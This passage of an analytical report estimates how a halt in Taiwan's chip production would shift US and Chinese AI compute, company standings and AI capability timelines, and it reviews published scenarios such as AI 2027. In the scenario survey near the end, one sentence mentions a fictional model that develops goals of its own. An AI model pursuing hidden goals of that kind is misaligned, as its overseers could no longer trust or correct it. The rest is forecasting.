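Estimated output in 2027 is 1 to 4 million H100-equivalents from the allied plants (midpoint 2.5 million) and 0.3 to 1.6 million from China's (midpoint 0.95 million). At the midpoints, if all allied output goes to the United States, China doesn't catch up because it receives fewer chips each year. After a very long halt, the ratio of US to Chinese capacity would settle near 2.6 to 1.

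China can overtake the United States only if it adds more chips each year. In the combination of the two ranges most favourable to China, it adds 1.6 million a year and the United States adds 1 million. If no chips wore out, China would close the existing gap of 31 million by 0.6 million a year, which would take about 52 years. If 10% of each country's chips wore out each year, it would take about 17.

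Growth affects the answer most. If China's flow started at 1.6 million and grew 50% a year while the American flow stayed at 1 million, China would overtake after about 6.2 years without wear and 5.3 years with 10% wear.

Growth of 50% may be optimistic for China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could fall from just under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1% in 2028 if it has no access to foreign memory. If Nvidia's output grew 2.5-fold a year over that period, Huawei's would grow about 1.6-fold in two years, or 25% a year. At that rate and from the same favourable starting point, China would need about seven years with wear and almost nine without.

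Allied production would also grow. If plants outside Taiwan packaged 11 million H100-equivalents a year by 2030, their output would have grown more than 60% a year from the midpoint of the 2027 range. China could then overtake only if its output grew even faster.

### Changing one assumption at a time

In the table's central case, the United States has 36 million H100-equivalents and China has 5 million. The flows are at their midpoints and stay constant, both sides lose 10% of their chips a year, and the halt lasts three years. Each row changes one assumption.

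| Change | US stock at the end (millions) | Chinese stock at the end (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (central case) | 33.0 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| Halt lasts one year | 34.9 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| Halt lasts five years | 31.5 | 6.8 | 4.6 |
| No wear | 43.5 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| 20% wear | 24.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| China's flow grows 50% a year | 33.0 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| Allied flow 1 million, Chinese flow 1.6 million | 29.0 | 8.0 | 3.6 |
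| Allied flow 4 million, Chinese flow 0.3 million | 37.1 | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| China has 1 million more smuggled chips | 33.0 | 6.9 | 4.8 |
| China keeps 2 million rented chips abroad | 33.0 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| Attacks destroy 10 million American H100-equivalents at the start | 25.7 | 6.2 | 4.1 |

The United States keeps its lead over China even if the halt is long. A year without Taiwan's chips lowers the ratio of US to Chinese stock from 7.2 to 6.4, and after five years the United States still has more than four times China's stock. The halt has a much larger effect on the absolute size of the US stock, which would have reached about 94 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 with normal growth but reaches only 35 million in the central case.

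Raising annual wear from zero to 20% also lowers the ratio only from 5.5 to 5.0, but it removes almost half of the American stock. At 10%, the United States would lose 3.6 million H100-equivalents in the first year and probably receive fewer, so its computing capacity would shrink. The ratio is more sensitive to a difference in wear between the two countries. If Chinese chips wore out at 20% a year and American ones at 10%, it would be 6.8 after three years. That could happen if owners of smuggled chips had no manufacturer support and could not get parts.

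The rates are assumptions. Epoch AI says only that AI hardware "generally lasts for several years" and that exact figures are controversial. Chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use in many places.

A constant rate may also exaggerate the early losses, because the stock is young. Suppose that every chip lasts exactly five years and that the stock has grown 2.6-fold a year. About 62% of the chips are then less than a year old when the halt begins, and another 24% are between one and two years old. Owners would have lost about 1% of their compute after one year, 5% after two, 14% after three and 38% after four, and the last chips would fail in the fifth year. Real lifetimes vary, which would smooth the curve, but it suggests that wear would remove little compute in a halt of a year or two and could remove a great deal in a halt of five.

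Owners could also use their chips for longer. Companies often retire working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity, and a halt in production would remove that reason. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of its small 2022 fleet during 2023, but expects no retirements in 2026 because customers still want older chips.

#### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese companies rent American AI chips in data centres outside China. As of early 2026, US export rules generally allowed this, subject to restrictions on use and checks against sanctions lists. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is one of Oracle's AI cloud customers. Epoch AI leaves this rented compute out of its Chinese totals, and the 2 million in the table is an illustration.

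Rented chips would be the least reliable part of China's supply in a conflict, because Washington could order American cloud companies to cut off their Chinese customers. It would first have to identify them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a "Know Your Customer" scheme, like the checks banks make, to enforce its existing policies. Smuggled chips are already in China, so nobody can cut off access to them by cancelling a contract.

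New smuggling is harder to predict. After a halt, Chinese buyers would offer more for chips, but owners would also value their chips more, and the United States would have more reason to watch shipments. Most smuggled chips seem to have passed through server assemblers or small cloud companies in Asia, and new deliveries to these companies would largely stop.

#### Attacks on data centres

A single campus holds a small part of the American stock of AI computing power. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, built for Anthropic, has computing power equivalent to roughly 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is about 2% of the U.S. total. An attacker would have to destroy more than a dozen sites of that size to remove the 10 million H100 equivalents in the table.

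China's sites are smaller. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. If Colossus 2 has reached the 1.4 million H100-equivalents that xAI planned, Horinger has about 100,000, or 2% of China's stock. Losing the same number of chips would hurt China far more than the United States, but an attacker would need more strikes to destroy that many in China.

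An attacker could idle a site's chips without damaging them by striking its substation. Large transformers take three to five years to replace, so the chips could be without power for longer than many of the production halts that analysts consider. Developers could move the chips, but only to a site with spare power.

### Which companies would come out ahead

Many AI developers do not own the chips they use, so a halt would affect the ranking of companies as well as countries. The next table shows how much compute the five best-equipped American developers used at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

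| Developer | Million H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google's own chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Rents from Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Meta's own chips, and some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Its own chips |

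OpenAI was narrowly ahead, but its interval overlaps heavily with Google DeepMind's. The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because neither company discloses how it divides its chips between its AI lab and other businesses.

A halt would hurt the fastest-growing developers most. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, so without new chips it would end the year 75% below its plan, compared with 62% for the world. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 GW of capacity by the end of 2026, and OpenAI's internal target for 2027 was in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 GW, a halt in January 2027 would leave OpenAI with half its target or less.

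During a halt, companies that own chips could still expand AI development by moving chips from other uses. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and DeepMind used less than a third of that. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to customers including Anthropic. Google could let some of those contracts expire and give the chips to DeepMind. Meta could similarly reassign the chips that choose advertisements and posts for its users, though those chips bring in most of its revenue.

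How badly a lab that rents chips would fare after a halt depends on who owns them. Oracle and CoreWeave have no leading AI lab, so they would have little reason to withhold chips from OpenAI and would charge the market price. Rental prices for AI chips had already risen about 30% in 2026 because supply was tight. Anthropic's position looks more awkward because it rents much of its compute from Google, a competitor. But Google earns a great deal from that business, and Anthropic planned to buy many of Google's chips outright in 2026, which Google would not be able to take back.

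Renting can also help a developer. In the spring of 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone equalled a quarter of the compute Anthropic had been using at the end of 2025. During a halt, a developer with plenty of revenue could keep growing by taking over capacity from companies that use it less profitably. The five leading developers held less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so there was a lot left to bid for.

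Google's advantage as an owner also depends on continued supply. Shipments of its chips reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That equalled 40% of all the computing capacity Google had owned nine months earlier. If Taiwan stopped producing chips, Google would still own the largest stock but would lose one of the fastest-growing supplies of new ones.

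### Pooling private clusters

A government could change the ranking faster than new chip production could by putting several companies' chips under one project. The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If Washington had given all of them to OpenAI, the company's compute would have immediately grown 3.5-fold. In the central case for a halt, new chips would add only about 7% a year to the American stock, before subtracting chips that wear out.

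A government could gain more capacity by also taking the hyperscalers' other chips. The hyperscalers held roughly 8.5 to 11 million H100-equivalents of the working stock, five to six times what OpenAI used. But taking them would shut down cloud services and the advertising systems that pay for much of the industry, so a government would probably do it only in an emergency.

China could gain less from pooling its compute because it has less of it. All the compute in China at the end of 2025, including the median estimate for smuggled chips, was about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly what OpenAI used. A Chinese national project would therefore have started about level with the largest American company and far behind an American national project.

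Pooling a country's chips doesn't add to its stock, and the combined machine would perform worse than its size suggests. Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium need different software, and the sites that house them have their own customers and contracts. A project could use them for separate jobs more easily than for one large training run.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that scarcity already gives the United States more reason to ensure that every chip goes to its most valuable use, even without a conflict. Its proposals include public funding for researchers who would otherwise be priced out. Such funding falls far short of seizing chips, but a government already steering chip supply during a shortage would find it easier to go further if production halted.

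### Two published arguments about the balance

A simulation posted online in mid-2025 had a worrying result for the United States. It starts from *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published that April, in which an American company called OpenBrain has about nine times the compute of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In the simulation, China invades Taiwan in either March or November 2026 and destroys its chip industry (both dates have passed without a war). When China invades, Washington gives OpenBrain the compute of its American rivals, which multiplies its capacity by 2.5, but OpenBrain's supply of new chips falls by a factor of 12 to 18. China pools its own companies' chips in May 2026, which also multiplies DeepCent's capacity by 2.5.

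The simulation uses two rules for turning compute into progress. If progress is proportional to compute, a November invasion leads to a tie after 41 months, when both sides have done the same total amount of computing. If progress grows with the square root of compute, the United States keeps its lead unless China steals an American model. If the theft happens in January 2027, the lead shrinks to three months with a March invasion and eight months with a November one.

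Two of the inputs look reasonable. The United States was receiving about 22 million H100-equivalents a year in 2026, so a fall to between 1 and 4 million would be a 5- to 22-fold cut. The pooling factor of 2.5 is somewhat low for the United States, though, where combining the compute of the five largest developers would have given 3.5 times OpenAI's compute.

The assumed growth of China's compute determines the result. DeepCent's compute grows fivefold a year both before and after the invasion. According to the post, an invasion would force both countries to rely on domestic chips, but the code reduces only the American supply. So in the month of a November invasion, DeepCent receives about five times as many new chips as OpenBrain, although the estimates for 2027 suggest that China would probably receive fewer. Fivefold growth was implausible even before an invasion, because the world's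 stock of compute tripled in 2025 and China's share of it has been falling.

With the author's inputs, DeepCent's stock passes OpenBrain's about 13 months after a November invasion. If both flows stayed at their level in the month of the invasion, overtaking would take 34 months. If the flows had the same ratio as the midpoints for 2027, DeepCent would not overtake at all. OpenBrain's remaining flow grows 3.4-fold a year in the simulation, which favors the United States, but it starts so low that this growth makes little difference in the first year.

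*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online essay, suggests that the United States might keep much of its advantage because China also depends on Taiwan. It argues that a war would probably leave neither side with Taiwan's output, and that Washington would stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling. The essay presents this conclusion as uncertain and calls for a model of how fast the two countries could expand production.

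Official and smuggled Nvidia chips made up about 60% of China's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, and TSMC manufactured nearly all of them. Much of the rest may also have come from Taiwan, because the Ascend dies that TSMC made for intermediaries could have supplied about 0.8 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's whole share of the stock. According to Epoch AI, China's economy is also 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as America's, though that figure covers all industries that use chips, of which AI compute is a small part.

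The argument is weaker for new production. SMIC's plants would keep working, as the essay acknowledges, while the American side would have to rely on TSMC's "Arizona fab plus whatever production Intel can manage". Without Taiwan's packaging, Intel's packaging lines would at first matter more than TSMC's new plants. If China ended its dependence on Taiwan's factories faster than the United States did, it could produce more new chips, and the American lead would last only as long as the stock of existing chips did.

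The essay also considers a case in which China disables the American plants by cyberattack and the United States retaliates against China's. Neither side would then receive any new chips. If both sides' chips wore out at the same rate, America's lead would stay at about 7 to 1 throughout the halt, so the essay suggests that its larger stock might be decisive.

The main risk the essay describes is a settlement in which the United States relaxes its export controls, or even shares TSMC's or ASML's technology, to end a Chinese blockade of Taiwan or seizure of an outlying island. American leaders who did not expect much from AI might see this as a minor concession, or as a new market for American companies. Figures for existing chips and new production partly support this concern. The world added about 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If a settlement restored that output and gave China a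 quarter of it, China would receive 7.5 million in a single year, more than its entire stock when the halt began.

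## How far a compute slowdown delays AI capability

A loss of chips matters for AI mainly because it delays progress, and the length of the delay depends on how closely progress follows compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this relationship. It measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate.

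METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times professionals on paid tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to AI systems. It fits a curve of AI success rate against human completion time, and a model's 50% horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. The measure averages over uneven abilities. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR (2026) also warns that people can't delegate every task shorter than the horizon, because some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or more.

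### Task length as a function of compute

Between 2019 and 2025 the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, and the compute that OpenAI spent on research and development (R&D) also grew at a steady exponential rate. R&D compute here means training runs and experiments, not the chips that serve customers. Whitfill and colleagues connect the two trends with two equations. The first is

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*),

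where *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is the quality of the algorithms. Doubling the quality of the algorithms has the same effect as doubling the compute. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ.

Here *E* is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as algorithms get better. If *E* grows steadily, *A* ends up growing at λ/β times the same rate. Putting the equations together gives

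growth of *Y* = *s* × (growth of *C* + (λ/β) × growth of *E*),

where *s* is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute. If training and experiments keep the same shares of R&D compute, the horizon grows in proportion to R&D compute, and halving the growth rate of one halves the growth rate of the other.

Whitfill and colleagues put *s* at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, doubling training compute alone would lengthen the horizon by 37%. Doubling experiment compute as well would lengthen it by about 85% once algorithms had improved in response.

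The result assumes that *s* stays constant at every scale and that algorithms adjust almost at once when compute growth changes. The most disputed assumption is that experiments, not researchers, limit algorithmic progress. This rules out the possibility that AI systems speed up AI research by supplying more labour. Whitfill and colleagues relax this assumption slightly in an appendix, where human researchers also contribute and OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

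### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to check whether *s* is constant. Each family has models of several sizes, trained with nearly the same methods but very different amounts of compute. If *s* is constant, plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of compute should give a straight line with the same slope in both families.

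The analysis used 30 data points. Some horizons came from running Llama on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and the others from scores on other benchmarks. With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The line flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

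Whitfill and colleagues do not call the result decisive, because it comes from only two families and some flattening remains. The flattening matters because when they let *s* decline with scale, the same slowdown delayed week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.

The test also holds algorithms fixed, so it can't show whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress. The time horizon may also be an unreliable measure of capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside the 2 to 30 minute range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, as a constant *s* would require.

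### From two days' work to a month's

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's 2025 projections of its compute spending, in which growth continues at about the old rate until 2028 and then slows. They forecast that AI systems will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 as the trend implies, and 80% of the time about seven years later than the trend implies. The tasks AI systems can complete 80% of the time are always shorter than those they can complete half the time, so more of the growth in their length has to happen in the slow years.

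The 2029 date already looks late. METR (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 on an enlarged set of tasks, compared with 165 days on the old set. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If the leading systems were at about 16 hours then, doubling every four months would bring them to 167 hours, one working month, by mid-2027. A halt in Taiwan at the start of 2027 could delay that milestone, but the slowdown in OpenAI's projections would come too late to affect it.

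Going from 16 to 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, or about 13.5 months at four months each. If compute growth halves, each doubling takes eight months and the full increase takes 27 months. The table applies the same rule to other slowdowns, assuming R&D compute would otherwise grow 2.6-fold a year, the same rate as the world's stock of compute.

| Growth of R&D compute | Months from 16 to 167 hours, four-month doubling | Months, seven-month doubling |
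|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold a year (no slowdown) | 13.5 | 24 |
| 2-fold | 19 | 33 |
| 1.6-fold (half the growth rate) | 27 | 47 |
| 1.3-fold (a quarter of the growth rate) | 54 | 95 |

A slowdown to twofold growth, the illustration used earlier for a lagging power grid, would therefore delay AI's ability to do month-long tasks by about five months. The delay would be longer if the underlying trend is slower, which it may be. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that on OpenAI's real internal work the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

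The starting point is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would shift the arrival of month-long tasks by about five months if the trend held, and by ten if compute growth had halved.

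### When compute stops growing

It is harder to apply the model to a full halt, because the assumption that algorithms adjust quickly fails. With *E* constant, algorithms still improve under the second equation, but by a smaller percentage each year. If λ and β are both about 1, their quality rises by the same absolute amount each year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year. Starting from that pace, algorithms would be 2.3 times as good after one year of a halt and 4.8 times after three, compared with 43 times after three years on trend.

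The horizon would then grow from 16 hours to about 23 after one year and 33 after three. Even if algorithms had been improving tenfold a year, the highest estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the horizon would reach only about 41 hours after three years. AI would effectively need more chips before it could do month-long tasks. A one-year halt would delay that by up to a year if production resumed at its previous level, and by longer if the plants reopened at lower output.

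Scarce compute might change what researchers look for. In the last decade they mostly sought methods that worked well at ever larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the main training stage improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. They consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when there is more compute to use them, so capability stagnates soon after compute stops growing. But the bias towards large scale may result from abundant chips. Researchers who expected no more chips would have a stronger incentive to find methods that work with the ones they had. Nobody has observed the leading developers under such a constraint, so the size of this effect is a guess.

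### Research against paying customers

Developers could also keep R&D compute growing during a halt by diverting chips that serve customers. If customers use a third of a developer's chips, in line with their share of AI power demand in 2025, cutting them off entirely would give the developer a one-time 50% increase in R&D compute, equal to about five months of growth at 2.6-fold a year. Diverting half of the customers' share would give a one-time increase equal to about three months of growth.

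A developer that moved chips from serving customers to research would lose revenue, and the loss per chip would grow as customers competed for a fixed number of chips. A developer that kept its customers could spend the revenue on renting more chips, and might end up with more R&D compute than one that turned customers away. The leading developers have so far funded much of their spending with outside investment, so one with patient investors or government backing could afford to favour research for longer.

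Developers can also shift R&D compute from experiments to final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. With that split, a developer could triple the compute for its final run by cutting experiment compute by just over a fifth. If *s* is 0.45, the larger run would lengthen a 16-hour horizon to about 26 hours, but the cut in experiments would slow algorithmic progress for later models.

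AI systems that do research also need chips. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. During a halt, each additional AI system doing research would use chips that could otherwise run experiments, train models or serve customers.

### Whether AI researchers could replace the missing chips

The recent acceleration in Anthropic's models is the main reason to doubt that compute alone drives progress. After an 11-week investigation inside the company, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that the models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on its version of a broad index of benchmarks (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as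 confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR calls the estimate very uncertain and notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would also give them more compute for experiments. Counting that increase cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

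Another compute-based explanation for the faster trend is that developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, until it used nearly as much compute as the earlier training stage. An online post, *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, argues that this expansion could account for the speed-up and would move the trend ahead by less than a year in total. In that case the trend would slow again even without a supply shock.

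Estimates of how well labour can replace compute in AI research depend heavily on how compute is measured. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between the two from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. This elasticity is above 1 when one input can readily replace the other and near 0 when research needs both in fixed proportions. The estimate was 2.58 using raw compute, but about zero using the number of experiments a lab could run at the scale of its largest models, because those experiments became more expensive as models grew.

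Both figures rest on only 27 observations, so neither deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, whereas the 2024 estimate for OpenAI puts compute for experiments at nine times that for final training runs. Tadepalli's reply to METR uses a formula between the two extremes, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, doubling the pace of progress with compute fixed would take about 3.5 times as much research labour.

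That formula gives a rough estimate of the delay if training compute stopped growing. Whitfill and colleagues attribute 46% of past horizon growth to better algorithms and the rest to training compute. If algorithms kept improving at their old pace, AI would take about 29 months to reach month-long tasks instead of 13.5. To avoid that delay, algorithms would have to improve 2.2 times as fast, which would take about four times as much research labour on top of what AI already contributes. The labour would have to keep growing after that, because ideas get harder to find.

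If AI could supply that growth by itself, progress would speed up with no additional chips or staff, which is called self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this requires each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, to make research at least 15% more productive. Claude gained 16 points between early 2025 and Opus 4.8, while Anthropic's staff came to report a fourfold gain in productivity from its newer models. That works out at about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high.

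The figure may be rising. In October 2026, Anthropic employees reported that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At 15% a point, productivity doubles every five points, so the newer model would meet the threshold if it scored less than five points above Mythos 5. METR regards these informal polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

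*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) holds the number of chips fixed, as a halt would. In its model, AI has to keep taking over more kinds of research task, and each chip has to get more research done. Without efficiency gains, the same chips are spread over more work, and if only efficiency grows, the tasks that still need people limit progress. Both conditions were met in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the simulations. The model counts only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves out training and experiments, so it does not address the objection that ideas need testing.

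Judgement is another obstacle. METR published its latest measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend continued on some abilities, but that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations designed by AI systems useful. Gains on checkable problems can also run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, so it can be made at most twice as fast.

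Whether experiments limit progress also affects who would gain from a halt. Suppose they do, and that the United States and China each pooled their chips, with the United States having seven times as many. Using the estimates that Whitfill and colleagues use, the American horizon would settle at about 5.6 times the Chinese one, or 2.4 times if China could copy American algorithms. If AI researchers could replace experiments and sustain their own acceleration, the gap could keep widening, because the United States would have seven times as many chips for running AI researchers.

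## Where AI scenarios place power, chip and Taiwan shocks

How much a supply cut delays AI depends partly on when it happens, because chip stocks, alternative plants and AI systems change from year to year. Scenario writers have to decide whether, when and why such a cut happens. In the best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, China debates an attack on Taiwan but holds back. In others, China invades in 2026 or goes to war in the 2030s. Several institutions organise their scenarios around questions other than chip and power supply.

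### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how the fictional company OpenBrain automates AI research and reaches superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task) in December 2027. The compute figures come from a supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025).

Dean projected that the world's stock of AI computing capacity would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. More efficient chips contribute a factor of about 1.35 to the yearly growth, and making more chips contributes a factor of 1.65. Packaging and memory limit how many chips can be made. Dean expected both industries to double their production capacity each year, but divided that growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. The supply of logic wafers would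 not limit production until after 2027, when growth in chip production would slow to about 1.25-fold a year.

In the forecast, Microsoft, Google and Amazon each own 18% of the world's compute at the end of 2027, and Meta and xAI own 9% each. The share used by the leading developer rises from 5% to 20%. China's share stays near 13%, but the part devoted to the most advanced AI grows from 2% to 12% of the world total as Beijing brings Chinese companies together.

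The table compares some of these projections with later estimates, in millions of H100-equivalents. For the three named owners, Dean's figure is the estimated stock at the end of 2024 plus the purchases expected in 2025.

| Quantity | Dean's projection | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 | 20 |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 | about 52 |
| Leading developer, around the end of 2025 | 1.6 | 1.7 (OpenAI) |
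| Google's chips, end of 2025 | 4.0 | 5 |
| Meta's chips, end of 2025 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| xAI's chips, end of 2025 | 1.5 | 0.55 |

The later figures are Epoch AI's, except the 2026 total, which extends its 2025 figure at 2.6-fold growth. Dean's totals were slightly low, and the forecast for the leading developer's compute was almost exactly right. Dean's largest error was on xAI, which had about a third of the chips forecast. The forecast for China's share was also too high. It was about 9% in Epoch AI's figures, including smuggled chips, although Dean also counted chips in Malaysia and Singapore that Chinese companies probably use.

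Dean was right that memory and packaging would limit production, but wafers were already scarce by September 2026, sooner than he expected.

The training runs in the story are probably larger than the real ones. OpenBrain finishes a run of 4e27 FLOP in February 2026, eight times the size of Grok 4's, the largest known. Its next run, which ends in March 2027, uses 2e28 FLOP. Unless a developer has done a larger run in secret, a halt in 2027 would come when the industry was at an earlier stage than OpenBrain is in the story.

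### Why China holds back in AI 2027

By mid-2026 in the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and its government has begun to merge its AI companies' research. More than 80% of the country's new chips go to a single site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Some party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan to remove the West's advantage in chips.

In AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, China steals the best model of the fictional American company OpenBrain in February 2027. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. By August, American AI is improving faster than Chinese AI, and hawks in Beijing again urge action against Taiwan. TSMC still supplies more than 80% of American AI chips at that point. Dependence on Taiwan would probably be higher than that figure, because dies made in Arizona still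 go to Taiwan for packaging. But China does not attack, at least through September 2027, and deliveries of new chips keep growing.

An attack in this story would be a result of the AI race itself, since Beijing discusses one only in response to the American lead in AI. The forecasters, who call themselves the AI Futures Project, also run the story as a game that starts in April 2027. They report that "sometimes Taiwan gets invaded" in these games and that a few end in a world war.

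In the story, OpenBrain has about 14% of a stock of roughly 40 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2027, or between 5 and 6 million. If new chips had stopped arriving then, it would have stayed near that level instead of averaging 15 million in the last quarter of the year. But the White House in the story has a plan to give OpenBrain the data centres of its American rivals, which would raise its share of world compute from 20% to 50%. The same 2.5-fold increase would bring 5.5 million H100-equivalents to about 14 million. OpenBrain would therefore have lost little compute from a halt if Washington had acted at once, though the country as a whole would have had far less than planned.

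The Chinese part of the scenario has not come true so far. In the scenario, Tianwan holds 40% of China's AI compute in early 2027, whereas Huawei's real site at Horinger has about 2%.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later work by the AI Futures Project, gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind it and changes what happens after the company finds that its best model has goals of its own. Some of the group's forecasters have also moved their median date for superintelligence into the 2030s, which leaves more time for a war unrelated to AI to break out first.

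### Scenarios in which China attacks

*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, which appeared online soon after *AI 2027*, keeps that scenario's technical assumptions but changes the politics. A trade war causes a depression in 2025, and by early 2026 the United States receives few chips from Taiwan. China, short of compute, brings forward an invasion it had always planned and attacks in late 2026. The United States stays out, partly because it no longer imports much from Taiwan. TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory to keep it from China.

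Both countries then start building the world's largest chip foundry, which will take more than four years. Meanwhile, the president limits OpenBrain's share of chips to leave some for other industries, while China pools everything it has and steals American research. China's new model is better than the best researcher at its leading company, but running thousands of copies helps less than expected because they all think alike. By the end of 2027, progress has nearly stopped in both countries.

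China's advantage in this story comes from theft and the American limit on OpenBrain, not from the loss of Taiwan. The United States would start a halt with roughly seven times as many chips as China, so a president who did not restrict their use could preserve a large lead. The story's assumed slowdown in algorithmic progress is more plausible. The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance halves during 2027, which is close to the 2.3-fold improvement in Whitfill and colleagues' model for the first year of a halt. But the story ends there, so it doesn't show how soon superhuman AI would arrive once the foundries opened.

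As of early December 2026, China had not invaded Taiwan, and the conditions that lead to the invasion had not appeared. Chips from Taiwan were reaching American companies in record numbers, and investment in AI was still growing.

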